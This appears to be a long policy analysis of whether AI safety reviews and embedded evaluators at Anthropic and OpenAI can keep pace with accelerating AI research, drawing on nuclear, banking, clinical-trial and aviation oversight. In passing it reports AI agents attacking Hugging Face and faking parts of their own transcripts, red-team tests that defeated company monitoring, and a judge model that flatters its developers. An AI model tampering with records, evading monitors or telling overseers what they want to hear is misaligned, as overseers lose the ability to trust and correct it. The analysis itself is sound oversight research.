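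Data may be harder to speed up. Former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of what AI systems would need to learn exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, gathering the first data would take months and the first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI developers, says that a shortage of experts limits this work and that rushing it will "just produce slop". Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data AI systems use. He thinks automated researchers would probably find it quickly, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

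Interconnects' earlier article *State of play of AI progress* objected to *AI 2027*, which forecast that AI research would speed up by a factor of 2 and eventually 100 within a few years. The article predicted plenty of progress but no obvious acceleration, because research depends on intuition and messy work with data. METR's finding of a near doubling at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that prediction. The article's other argument is still persuasive: developers treat popular benchmarks as training goals and buy data that closely resembles them, so rising scores can exaggerate how much models have improved in general.

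METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. Recent forecasts have been too low. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation data, Todd projects that AI systems will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, a curve that starts near zero can flatten as the remaining tasks get harder.

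The best current estimate of s is therefore about 2, for one company's internal models on tasks that are easy to grade. Nobody has measured an s of 5 or 10, but s could reach 5 before a review system designed for 2 had handled many cases.

### What this does to a yearly audit

If the leading model changes every seven weeks, it changes about seven times between yearly audits. Six months after an audit of the leading model, three or four others will have overtaken it. A single company can produce new models even faster, as Anthropic's three training runs between July and October suggest. Public releases will also become a worse guide to the pace if companies keep more of their best models for internal use.

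The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly survey of the evidence for policymakers, first came out in January 2025. That October, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the report's lead writers Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced an interim update because an annual report could not keep up with the field. Since January, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The best systems' time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to more than two hours by August. The writers published more often while trying to keep the report's standards and expert contributions.

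A yearly audit of a company's practices would hold up better, provided that someone watches for the moment when those practices stop working.

### Measures of whether oversight keeps pace

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that could reveal that moment. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing what AI systems produce. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving people with less hands-on knowledge. It can also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs and free up staff time for checking. The table lists the metrics and to what extent anyone was collecting them when the paper came out in March 2026.

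| Metric | What it would help to show | State of collection |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Potential for automation | Companies commonly publish them |
| AI systems compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still add value | A few related studies |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Capacity for oversight | Related tests exist, but may not match real company systems |
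| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Need for oversight | Many developers run them, and several publish results |
| Gains in computing efficiency | Pace of progress | Researchers can calculate them partly from existing data |
| Staff surveys on AI use | Gains in safety teams and other teams | Anthropic has published some results |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Need for oversight, and how much takes place | Companies must first define the decisions |
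| How researchers spend their time | Time spent on oversight | Needs new tracking software |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | The oversight gap itself | Needs a new tracking system |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Need for oversight | Some companies are starting to build detection systems |
| Number and performance of researchers | Capacity for oversight | Staff records exist, but need compiling |
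| How companies divide their computing power | Extent of automation | Companies track total use, but need to classify it |
| Computing's share of research spending | Extent of automation | Accounts contain the data |
| What AI systems may do without approval | Need for oversight | Companies set permissions, but need to document them systematically |

The most direct measure is the ninth, the rate of defects, but it is also one of the hardest to collect. The laboratory that wants its new model to judge 1,000 alignment methods would have to record which verdicts people checked and how closely, then count how many at each level of checking turned out to be wrong. A rising share of errors in verdicts that people had checked would be good evidence that oversight was failing. But errors in this kind of research may be found only much later, if at all.

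Anthropic evidently collects more data than it publishes. The data it gave METR included team surveys, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. METR was studying speed, so its public summary of that data unsurprisingly does not cover defects that reviewers missed or what AI systems are allowed to do without approval. As a result, outsiders have learned more about how fast Anthropic's research is moving than about whether its checks are keeping up.

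Even a full set of metrics would have weaknesses. Most metrics record automation only after it has happened, so there may be little time to act once they look worrying. At an s of 5, the best models would gain almost 19 points between one quarterly report and the next. Progress might also depend on a single task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that task could speed everything up while barely changing the metrics. Because companies would collect most of the numbers, they could understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures or run the surveys, and that governments receive the most sensitive figures in confidence.

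### Which findings would be out of date

Rearranging the formula shows that a finding still arrives in time if the speed is no higher than the tolerance in points divided by 15 × T. The tolerance depends on what the reviewers examined. Suppose that a finding about one model stays valid through three points of progress, a finding about a training process through ten, and a finding about a company's practices through twenty. Nobody has measured these tolerances, and the last two are guesses meant only to show how much the highest speed depends on what was reviewed.

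| Length of review | Highest s for one model | Highest s for a training process | Highest s for company practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days | 12 | 41 | 81 |
| Four weeks | 2.6 | 8.7 | 17 |
| Eleven weeks | 0.9 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| One year | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

For single models, the claim that findings arrive out of date is already largely true. An eleven-week review would be too slow even without further speed-up. A four-week review would be just fast enough at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, but its finding would stay useful for only about nine days. At an s of 5, reviewers would need to finish within two weeks. If a finding should remain useful for as long as it took to produce, all the speeds in the table have to be halved.

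The claim is much weaker for training processes and company practices. With these tolerances, reviewers could spend eleven weeks reviewing a company's practices even if research moved at six times the baseline speed. A yearly audit would be too infrequent at twice the baseline speed, unless reviewers updated it during the year.

The calculation also overstates how far reviewers fall behind if they keep receiving data. Anthropic finished training at least one new model during METR's eleven-week review, and METR could include results from unreleased models, not only from those that existed in August. And some findings stay true however fast research moves. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July is one example, though it will be less and less useful for predicting how later models behave.

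## Does keeping inspectors inside the company make review faster?

Embedded evaluators can finish a review sooner because they do much of the preparation before anyone asks for a finding. They still have to interpret the evidence, and the company still has to act on it. Inspectors have worked inside American nuclear plants and large banks for decades, and two of the best-known failures there had more to do with misread evidence and slow action than with poor access.

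### How presence saves time

In the earlier example, a laboratory wants its new model to judge 1,000 alignment methods. Outsiders brought in for this review might need four weeks: one to agree on access, one to learn the laboratory's systems, one to test the model, and one to write up the result while the laboratory checks it for secrets. An embedded team would already have agreed on access and learned the systems for an earlier review, so it could finish in two weeks.

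Shortening a review from four weeks to two would double the pace of research it could keep up with. If a finding about one model holds through three points of progress on the Epoch index, that pace would rise from 2.6 to 5.2 times the recent one. Both durations are invented for illustration.

An embedded team can also start reviewing a model before it is finished. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. If such a team noticed that a model being trained as a judge tended to approve whatever its developers seemed to prefer, the laboratory could change the training while it was still running. Outsiders who first saw the finished model would have to discover the problem from its answers, and the laboratory would then have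 to retrain the model or do without it.

Evaluators who watch the training can also study how the models are produced, and those findings probably stay useful longer than findings about one model.

Inspectors who work on site can still be delayed if they rely on the company for records. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked on OpenAI's premises but had to wait for OpenAI to find and hand over the right transcripts. They might have waited less if they could have searched the records themselves, though someone would still have had to work out which agents had taken part.

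The testing itself doesn't become quick either. METR lists two exercises in which people tried to defeat a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, one at Anthropic in the spring and one at OpenAI in the autumn. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI. Each exercise took three weeks and revealed new vulnerabilities. If three weeks is typical for one well-defined question, a team that spends no time on access or writing can keep up with research at about 3.5 times the recent pace, with the same three-point tolerance.

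Nobody has yet measured how much faster review is when inspectors work inside an AI company. METR's team moved into Anthropic in mid-October, and METR's reviews of the August risk report came too soon afterward to show how fast the team works under the new terms.

### Anthropic's terms

The current arrangements date from 12 September, when Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. He wanted them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that day.

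Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it told reporters that in the long run the money should come "from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

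METR has much deeper access. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. After negotiations over publication in the autumn, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

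These terms come close to what Amodei promised. Excluding model architecture could still matter, for example if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. METR's staff might then need the architectural details they are not allowed to see to judge whether the company's monitoring still works.

The size of the team is a more immediate limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that employee-level access also means an employee's volume of documents. He thinks six people who try to read the internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests will spend most of their capacity keeping up. Krell has audited large computer systems but doesn't claim to have seen METR's work, so this is an informed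 guess. It still points to a real difficulty, because automated research increases the amount of material each month and the team does not grow with it.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their roles. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). It will separately assess the company's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

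METR's part of the new agreement lets it query versions of the model saved during training, read records of what the model did and see what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within that one training run. This access could help METR settle whether training has taught a model to stop misbehaving or only to hide it, which it could not settle in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers can therefore find out more, whether or not the access saves time.

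Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, testing claims that the two organisations agreed on in advance. Apollo will publish one report on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal deployment and whether OpenAI could detect subversive behaviour. Each report will also list the questions Apollo could not assess.

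According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI may withhold data because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not withhold data or ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

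A further rule lets Apollo publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or wait for OpenAI's statement before telling the public. The rule protects the public from rumour, and because it covers publication, it need not delay a warning to OpenAI. But it loses some of the time Apollo saves by being able to question staff in person.

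The restriction to approved staff probably does more damage. A company can approve people only for planned conversations, and much of the value of working inside a company comes from unplanned ones. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff at all, and that none can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work.

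In September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists what would make embedded evaluation credible: meaningful independence, several evaluators with different expertise, transparency, protection against retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. The signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would benefit from generous terms but also know from experience which restrictions hinder their work. The table compares some of these conditions with the two arrangements whose terms are best known.

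| The Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The same systems and data as senior staff who assess comparable risks, except third parties' sensitive data | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; others only once OpenAI is involved |
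| Full editorial control, with a time-limited redaction process | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
| Several evaluators across the main risks | METR, with SecureBio and Faculty on more limited terms | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject |

METR's position at Anthropic meets most of these conditions, and the clearest gap is the exclusion of architecture. Apollo's is far from meeting the conditions on access to systems and staff. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees by then, so he may have a grievance as well as inside knowledge.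 Mowshowitz, an outsider, reached a similar verdict but welcomed the agreements, because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them and the evaluators are credible.

OpenAI responds that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. The response about standards is only partly convincing because, although no binding standard exists, the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before OpenAI signed.

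A narrow scope can make one review faster, since Apollo knows from the first day which models and records it needs. But the time saved is lost when a new question comes up, because the two sides then have to agree on new claims, models and staff. Four months is also a long time for work on particular models, since the best score on the Epoch index rises by five points in that time at the recent pace and would rise by ten at twice that pace.

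### Inspectors at nuclear plants

AI companies are now trying out on-site inspectors, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required at nuclear plants. Plant owners must give these resident inspectors rent-free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The NRC has traditionally kept at least two inspectors at each site, supported by specialists from regional offices, and rotated each one out after at most seven years. The inspectors walk through the plant, attend meetings and read the operator's reports of faults.

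Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while coolant containing boric acid leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and corroded the reactor's lid. In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzles found a cavity in the lid about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only a stainless steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressurised coolant.

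There had been many signs of corrosion. Workers had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid two years earlier. Fine rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, which staff had to change every couple of days instead of once a month, and the coolers that cleaned the air around the reactor needed repeated washing. The inspectors knew about several of these problems. The Government Accountability Office, which examined the case for Congress in 2004, concluded that the NRC should have detected the corrosion but did not, partly because its inspections and assessments gave it an inaccurate picture of the plant. The NRC regarded the plant as a good performer and did not consider boric acid corrosion an urgent danger, so its inspectors had little reason to connect the clogged filters with a hole in the lid.

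More access would not have helped the inspectors much, because they could already see the evidence but did not understand what it meant. Evaluators at an AI company could make the same mistake with a monitoring system that raises many alarms, especially if the staff around them had got used to treating the alarms as noise. AI evaluators also face a difficulty that the nuclear inspectors did not, because the system they are inspecting can tamper with the records. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own transcripts.

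The NRC was also slow to act on the part of the problem it did suspect. In August 2001 it asked operators of similar reactors about cracked nozzles, and its staff later drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The operator wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002, and the two sides settled on 16 February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency let the plant keep running largely because it wanted to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

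One failure at one plant does not show that resident inspectors are ineffective, since the accidents they prevented are hard to count. Nuclear plants also change more slowly than AI companies. An inspector can spend seven years learning a reactor that stays much the same, while an evaluator who learned everything about a company's best model in the spring may find three newer ones in use by autumn.

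### Supervisors and Silicon Valley Bank

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. Silicon Valley Bank was not among the very largest, but from 2021 it had a dedicated team of Federal Reserve supervisors with continuing access to its managers and records. It failed on 10 March 2023. That April, Vice Chair Michael Barr published a review he had led of the Federal Reserve's supervision of the bank, which describes in detail what the supervisors knew and when.

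The supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how it planned for a shortage of cash, and in May 2022 they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered their rating of its management and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fix the problems. They still had not finished it when the bank failed about seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, around three times as many as comparable banks.

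The bank failed sixteen months after the findings on cash planning, in a run that took about a day. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next morning.

Barr concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did find weaknesses, they did not make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. Staff told his reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr took office only in July 2022, so his account puts much of the blame on policies he inherited. The dates and the number of open findings do not depend on his interpretation.

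The bank left its supervisors' warnings unresolved, so writing findings twice as fast would only have added to the unresolved warnings. An embedded evaluator who reports within two weeks that a laboratory's judge is unreliable also achieves little if the laboratory keeps using it. Even if reviewers have no authority to stop a developer, the two sides can agree beforehand who must respond to a finding and by when.

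### Does closer supervision lower risk?

Famous failures are a biased sample, because a bank that supervisors steered away from trouble does not make the news. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this bias by comparing similar banks that received different amounts of supervision for a reason that had little to do with how risky they were. The Federal Reserve System supervises banks through twelve districts, and records of supervisors' working hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention. A bank of a given size may be among the five largest in one district but rank much lower in another.

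The banks with more supervision held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that closer supervision reduces risk, and some evidence that it need not be expensive for the company. However, a top-ranked bank might differ from its match in ways the comparison missed, such as being more prominent locally.

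The result only partly applies to AI companies. The economists measured how many hours supervisors spent on a bank, not whether they worked inside it. Bank supervisors also have the legal power to lower a rating, restrict a merger or issue an enforcement order. Evaluators at AI companies are there by invitation, and the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Punto Informatico reports that Amodei has since called for a law that would cover third-party evaluators, among other things. Until there is one, the study is better evidence for giving evaluators more time and people than for expecting companies to change course when evaluators object.

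### Capture

Inspectors who work inside a company can gradually come to see its assumptions as common sense, even without corruption. Economists call this capture. Inspectors rely on employees for information, eat lunch with them and may hope to work there one day. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study its supervisors. One told him he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

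A reviewer who has come to side with the company can work very fast, because they see little need for another test. A short review lag is therefore a poor measure of success by itself.

AI evaluators face other pressures besides friendship. The companies choose them and can decline to invite them back, a worry that influenced the Hugging Face investigators when they drafted their report. Business ties add to the pressure. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, which seems to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives but thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, whose own researchers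 are the main audience for the findings.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that almost anyone qualified to review a leading laboratory will know people who work there. These ties are a reason to check METR's reasoning closely, though METR's criticism of Anthropic's earlier risk report suggests that they have not stopped it from voicing disagreement.

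The NRC rotates inspectors to guard against capture, but frequent rotation takes time away from review. If an evaluator needs a month to learn a company's systems, that month is about 1% of a seven-year posting, 8% of a one-year posting, and 25% of a four-month posting like Apollo's. The shortest postings therefore lose much of the familiarity that made embedding faster, and even they will not prevent capture if it can set in within weeks. One-year postings with staggered starts look like a reasonable compromise, since most of the team would always know the systems. They would be hard to fill if companies barred anyone embedded at one laboratory from moving to another, a measure that came up in the autumn's negotiations.

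Rotating inspectors also has little effect on regulatory capture among more senior officials. At Davis-Besse, officials at NRC headquarters, not the plant's inspectors, agreed to the later shutdown date.

Using several evaluators makes it harder for one friendly team to settle a question. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Adding evaluators mostly takes up staff time, because the company has to brief each team and check each report. Reviewers also lose time if they must agree on a joint text, which they can avoid by publishing separately and explaining where they differ, as the Forum recommends. OpenAI's four evaluators provide less of this protection than four teams studying the same subject would. They mostly work on different subjects, so if Transluce misjudged the company's alignment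 tests, the other three might not notice.

Outside funding need not slow a review once the money is available. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to work at Anthropic without Anthropic's money. Few other evaluators could do that, and a pooled or government fund would take time to set up, so a company that wants more evaluators quickly will probably have to pay them itself, as Anthropic is doing with Accenture. The Forum would accept such payment as long as it does not depend on the findings. But it also wants evaluators to be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report, and a client that can decline to renew their contract cannot easily give them that confidence.

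Another of the Forum's conditions is that companies let evaluators communicate with the board and other oversight bodies promptly and without filtering. This would help against capture and also save time. An evaluator who thinks the laboratory's judge is unreliable could tell the directors the same day, instead of first persuading the managers who want to use it.

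## Would a standing review body decide faster than one assembled for each case?

A standing review body would decide faster than a panel assembled for one case only if the case spent less time in its queue than the panel would spend getting ready. The standing body can start work the day a case arrives, unless it is busy with earlier ones. A new panel must first find its members, agree terms with the company and arrange access. In the autumn, Anthropic took 33 days to reach workable terms with evaluators after promising that they could publish freely.

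### What has to exist before the first case

Suppose the laboratory with 1,000 alignment methods asks on a Monday whether it may use its new model to judge them, and wants an answer by Friday. To meet that deadline, the review body must already have its reviewers appointed, with enough of them on call to form a quorum. Any who will handle classified material, such as the weapons information used in some model tests, need security clearance, and the US government can take most of a year to grant its higher levels. The body also needs funding that doesn't depend on its decisions, and legal authority to see the evidence and enforce the result.

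Finally, the laboratory needs somewhere to appeal. An appeal need not delay the decision, because the first ruling can stand while the appeal is heard. Reviewers can also rule quickly with less risk if a court can correct their mistakes.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, is a standing body. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven judges in advance. They take turns on duty for a week at a time, helped by security-cleared legal staff, and a separate court of three judges hears appeals. The duty judge can deal with an urgent request within days. Critics object that the court approves nearly every request and usually hears only the government's side, so weak opposition may partly explain its speed.

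No reviewer of AI has all of these. The European Union's AI Office comes closest on legal authority. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, fine their developers, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts. But Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for. Founders Pledge was raising money for groups that would help, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. The office's powers also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, and the laboratory might use its judge only internally.

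The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has government staff but no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft it describes would authorize $100 million a year for three years for evaluations and voluntary standards, so the center still could not block an AI developer's work.

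METR has staff, money and continuing access at Anthropic, but no legal authority. Its findings are not binding, so there is nothing to appeal. None of these organisations is responsible for ruling on trust decisions, so none has a reason to keep a quorum ready.

### Why a quick reviewer needs spare time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how long a standing body would take. If a team can finish μ reviews a year and receives λ requests a year, the average time from request to finding is

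W = 1 / (μ − λ) years.

A team that can do 12 reviews a year takes a month on average to finish a review once it begins. The table shows, for such a team, how the total time, including the wait, grows with the number of requests, and how it changes if a second, equally fast team shares the same queue. For two teams, the average total time is W = 1 / (μ(1 − ρ²)), where μ is the number of reviews each team can do per year and ρ is the share of the time each team is busy.

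| Requests a year | Average time, one team | Part of it spent waiting | Average time, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 1 month | 1.1 months |
| 9 | 4 months | 3 months | 1.2 months |
| 11 | 12 months | 11 months | 1.3 months |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 1.3 months |

A team that can complete 12 reviews a year can in principle keep up with 11 requests. But reviews vary in length, and requests sometimes arrive close together. If three requests arrive during a long review, the team falls behind, and it can reduce the backlog by only one review a year.

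The one-team formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that most reviews are short while a few are very long (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the team takes one case at a time, in order, and that nobody withdraws. If every review took exactly a month, the waiting time would halve, and the total time at 11 requests a year would fall from 12 months to six and a half. If companies also booked their reviews at even intervals, nobody would wait unless requests exceeded 12 a year. Bunched requests lengthen the wait, and AI companies often release models within days of each other. The formula gives a long-run average, so a new team with 11 requests a year, starting without a backlog, would take many years to reach the twelve-month figure.

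Suppose a one-off panel needs a month to assemble and a month to review. The standing team takes the same two months at six requests a year, but four months at nine. This comparison favors the one-off panel because it assumes that qualified reviewers are always available. In practice, both would draw on the same few people.

Faster research lengthens the queue. If new models arrive 1.5 times as often and each needs a review, six requests become nine and the average time rises from two months to four. Research also moves 1.5 times as fast during those four months, so three times as much gets done during a review. At twice the pace, the single team never catches up. With a busy team, the delay therefore grows as research speeds up, whereas premise 2 of the reply was that review takes a fixed amount of human time.

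This solution is expensive because the two teams in the table are each idle more than half the time at 11 requests. They can build new tests in quiet weeks, but their funder has to pay for them to stay available. A fee for each review discourages spare capacity, since evaluators then earn most when their calendars are full. A yearly retainer would work better.

Sharing reviewers between companies also shortens waits. Two laboratories that each sent 11 requests a year to their own team would wait a year on average, but just over six months if both teams served a common queue. The companies' idea of barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another would lose this advantage.

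### How many reviewers there are

METR's *Updates* page lists eight reviews or tests of particular companies between March and early November 2026. The Frontier Risk Report, the Hugging Face investigation and the study of research speed at Anthropic bring the total to eleven, or about one a month. This happens to be the imaginary team's rate, but METR's staff ran several of these projects at once, and the projects ranged from one person's three weeks of testing to a study of four companies. The total also depended on what companies were willing to have reviewed, so METR might have been able to do more.

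METR did this with a small staff. It names 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, and CNBC (2026) puts its full-time workforce below 50, compared with thousands at the leading laboratories. If the six people at Anthropic are all among those 25, one company now occupies about a quarter of METR's technical staff.

METR has had more trouble finding people than money. It recently received $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider it was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time. At that rate, ignoring all other costs, $71 million would pay about 140 researchers for a year.

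METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is more positive, noting that candidates have shown strong interest and that METR has recruited from leading doctoral programmes. METR may well be hiring good people but too few of them. Some hiring also moves reviewers between organisations without adding to the total. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list.

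The field can grow, at least for simpler work. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do particular jobs, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 this year, according to CNBC. Designing such tests requires less knowledge of a laboratory's internal systems than judging a trust decision does, so the company's growth is only weak evidence that the number of in-depth reviewers could grow as fast. Kevin Werbach, who leads a research group on accountable AI at the Wharton business school, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now."

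Most evaluators don't have donors like METR's. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that a small assessor can come to depend on contracts from a single developer. They cite research on financial auditing, where such incentives bias findings in management's favour. Their preferred model is TÜV, the German family of inspection bodies, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Such an association can pay for spare inspectors that no single boiler owner would want to employ. But it is still an industry body, and AI developers would have to accept that it might rule against its members.

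### How data monitoring committees work

Medical researchers have long used standing reviewers, such as data monitoring committees, who can act within a day. A data monitoring committee is a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who watch the results of a clinical trial while it is running. The sponsor, usually a drug company, appoints the members before the first patient enrols. A written charter sets out how often they meet, who may see which data, and what would lead them to recommend stopping the trial.

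During the trial, a separate statistician prepares confidential reports for the committee that compare patients on the drug with those on the placebo. The sponsor and the trial's doctors normally don't see these comparisons, so early results can't influence how they run the trial. After each meeting, the committee recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor makes the final decision, but a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have to explain why to regulators, ethics boards and courts.

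In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol, on about 15,000 people. The company had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive praised it to investors on 30 November. On 2 December the trial's monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug.

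The committee could move so quickly because it already had nearly everything it needed. Its members knew the trial, the data arrived on a schedule, and the charter specified who would inform whom. The committee did not have to negotiate access to the death records after the deaths began to look suspicious.

A similar committee for the laboratory's judge would receive regular batches of verdicts with the results of human checks. It could also write test cases with known answers and keep them secret, so that the laboratory couldn't train its model, even by accident, to pass them. In a trial, secrecy instead keeps people from acting on the results too early.

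The comparison does not extend to the evidence. Deaths are easy to count, and random assignment makes it fairly clear what caused the difference. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model judges alignment methods honestly, and errors in its judgments may take months to appear. A committee could therefore act in a day on a sharp rise in wrong verdicts but would need much longer to decide whether a model was hiding its aims. Pfizer also knew it would eventually need a regulator's approval to sell the drug, whereas a laboratory needs no regulator's approval to use a model as its internal judge.

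### What happened when Boeing checked its own aircraft

A regulator with too few staff can also shorten the queue by letting the company do some of the checking. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorized selected employees of aircraft manufacturers to carry out inspections, approve test results and confirm that designs meet its rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

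The FAA delegated more of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing as the project went on. By November 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, up from 28 of 87 early in the project, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

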